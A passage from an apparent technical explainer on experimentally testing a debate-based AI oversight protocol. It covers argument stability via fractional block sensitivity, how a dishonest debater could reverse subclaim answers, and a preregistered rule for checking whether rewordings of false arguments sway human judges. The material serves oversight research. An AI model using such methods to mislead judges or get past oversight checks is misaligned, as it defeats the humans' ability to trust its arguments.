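Reversing one answer at a time would reveal only the postponement problem and suggest that ρ is 1. The true value is 2, because Bob could toss a coin to decide whether to reverse the postponement answer or both of the others. Each answer would then be wrong half the time, but the conclusion would be wrong every time.

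Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the smallest ρ for which an argument is stable equals a known quantity called fractional block sensitivity. A block, B, is a set of subclaims whose answers are reversed together. Let c be 1 if reversing the block changes the conclusion and 0 if it doesn't. The experimenter gives each block a weight w of at least zero and finds

ρ = the largest possible sum of w × c over all blocks,

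where the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim add up to at most 1. In the example, the postponement block and the block with the other two subclaims can each have a weight of 1, so ρ = 2.

Human judges won't all draw the same conclusion, so c has to become the change in verdict probability. Suppose 90% of judges conclude that Bali is out when all three subclaims hold. That share falls to 10% if the postponement answer is reversed and to 20% if both of the other answers are reversed. Reversing only one of those other two lowers it by just 5 percentage points. The two large changes are 0.8 and 0.7, so ρ is about 1.5. It is lower than 2 partly because some judges ignore the answers they were given.

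Three subclaims have eight combinations of answers, but ten have 1,024, which would require more than 100,000 verdicts at 100 judges per combination. Short lists also suit the protocol because the bound on Bob's computation grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim. If a longer list is unavoidable, the experimenter can test single answers, then pairs, then larger blocks. Stopping early gives only a lower limit on ρ, because an untested block might still reverse the conclusion.

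Stability also has to hold at every step the debate might reach, so the experimenter should sample claims from all levels of the argument. The experimenter can test just the breakdown into subclaims that Alice chose, since an honest Alice needs only one stable breakdown.

### A decision rule to register in advance

In the false-argument example with K = 1, the assumption to test is that no meaning-preserving rewording raises acceptance of a false argument by the margin of 13.3 points or more. Only increases matter, because a rewording that makes a false argument less convincing is harmless.

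Before collecting verdicts, the experimenter registers the judge pool, the version of the debaters, the models that write and pick the rewordings, the number of candidate rewordings, the meaning checks and the reasons for excluding judges. The experiment uses 15 false arguments, drawn at random from the trained debaters' debates. About 1,050 judges read the original of each argument and another 1,050 read the chosen rewording. If every true gain is 5 points, all 15 arguments will pass at least 80% of the time. The same 2,100 judges can read all 15 arguments, one version of each, which takes each judge about 47 minutes.

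The rule for ρ needs its own threshold, set here at 4. To allow for chance, the experimenter calculates ρ once from the upper confidence limits on the changes in verdict probability and once from the lower limits, adjusting both sets of limits for the number of blocks.

| Result | Rewording | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Counts for the assumption | The upper end of the 90% interval is below 13.3 points for all 15 arguments, and the deliberately weakened arguments lost support | All blocks tested, and ρ is below 4 when calculated from the upper limits |
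| Counts against it | The lower limit on the gain, adjusted for 15 comparisons, is above 13.3 points for at least one argument | ρ is above 4 when calculated from the lower limits, even if some blocks are untested |
| Neither | Anything else | Anything else |

With a standard error of 2 points, an argument passes if its measured gain is below about 10 points and counts against the assumption if the gain is above about 19. The second limit is farther from the margin because, with 15 arguments, at least one could easily show a large gain by chance. The passing limit needs no such adjustment because all 15 arguments have to pass.

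If all 15 pass, the experimenter can say with 95% confidence that this search produces a gain above the margin in fewer than 20% of such arguments. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 62 arguments. Even one clear failure counts against the assumption, because the protocol's condition covers every argument and every wording.

The experimenter should also register what to do after an inconclusive result. In an example by Isager and Fitzgerald, a company keeps collecting data until it reaches a conclusion. Testing again after each new batch of judges gives the experiment extra chances to pass by luck, so the experimenter should either fix the number of judges in advance or register a stricter limit for each test.
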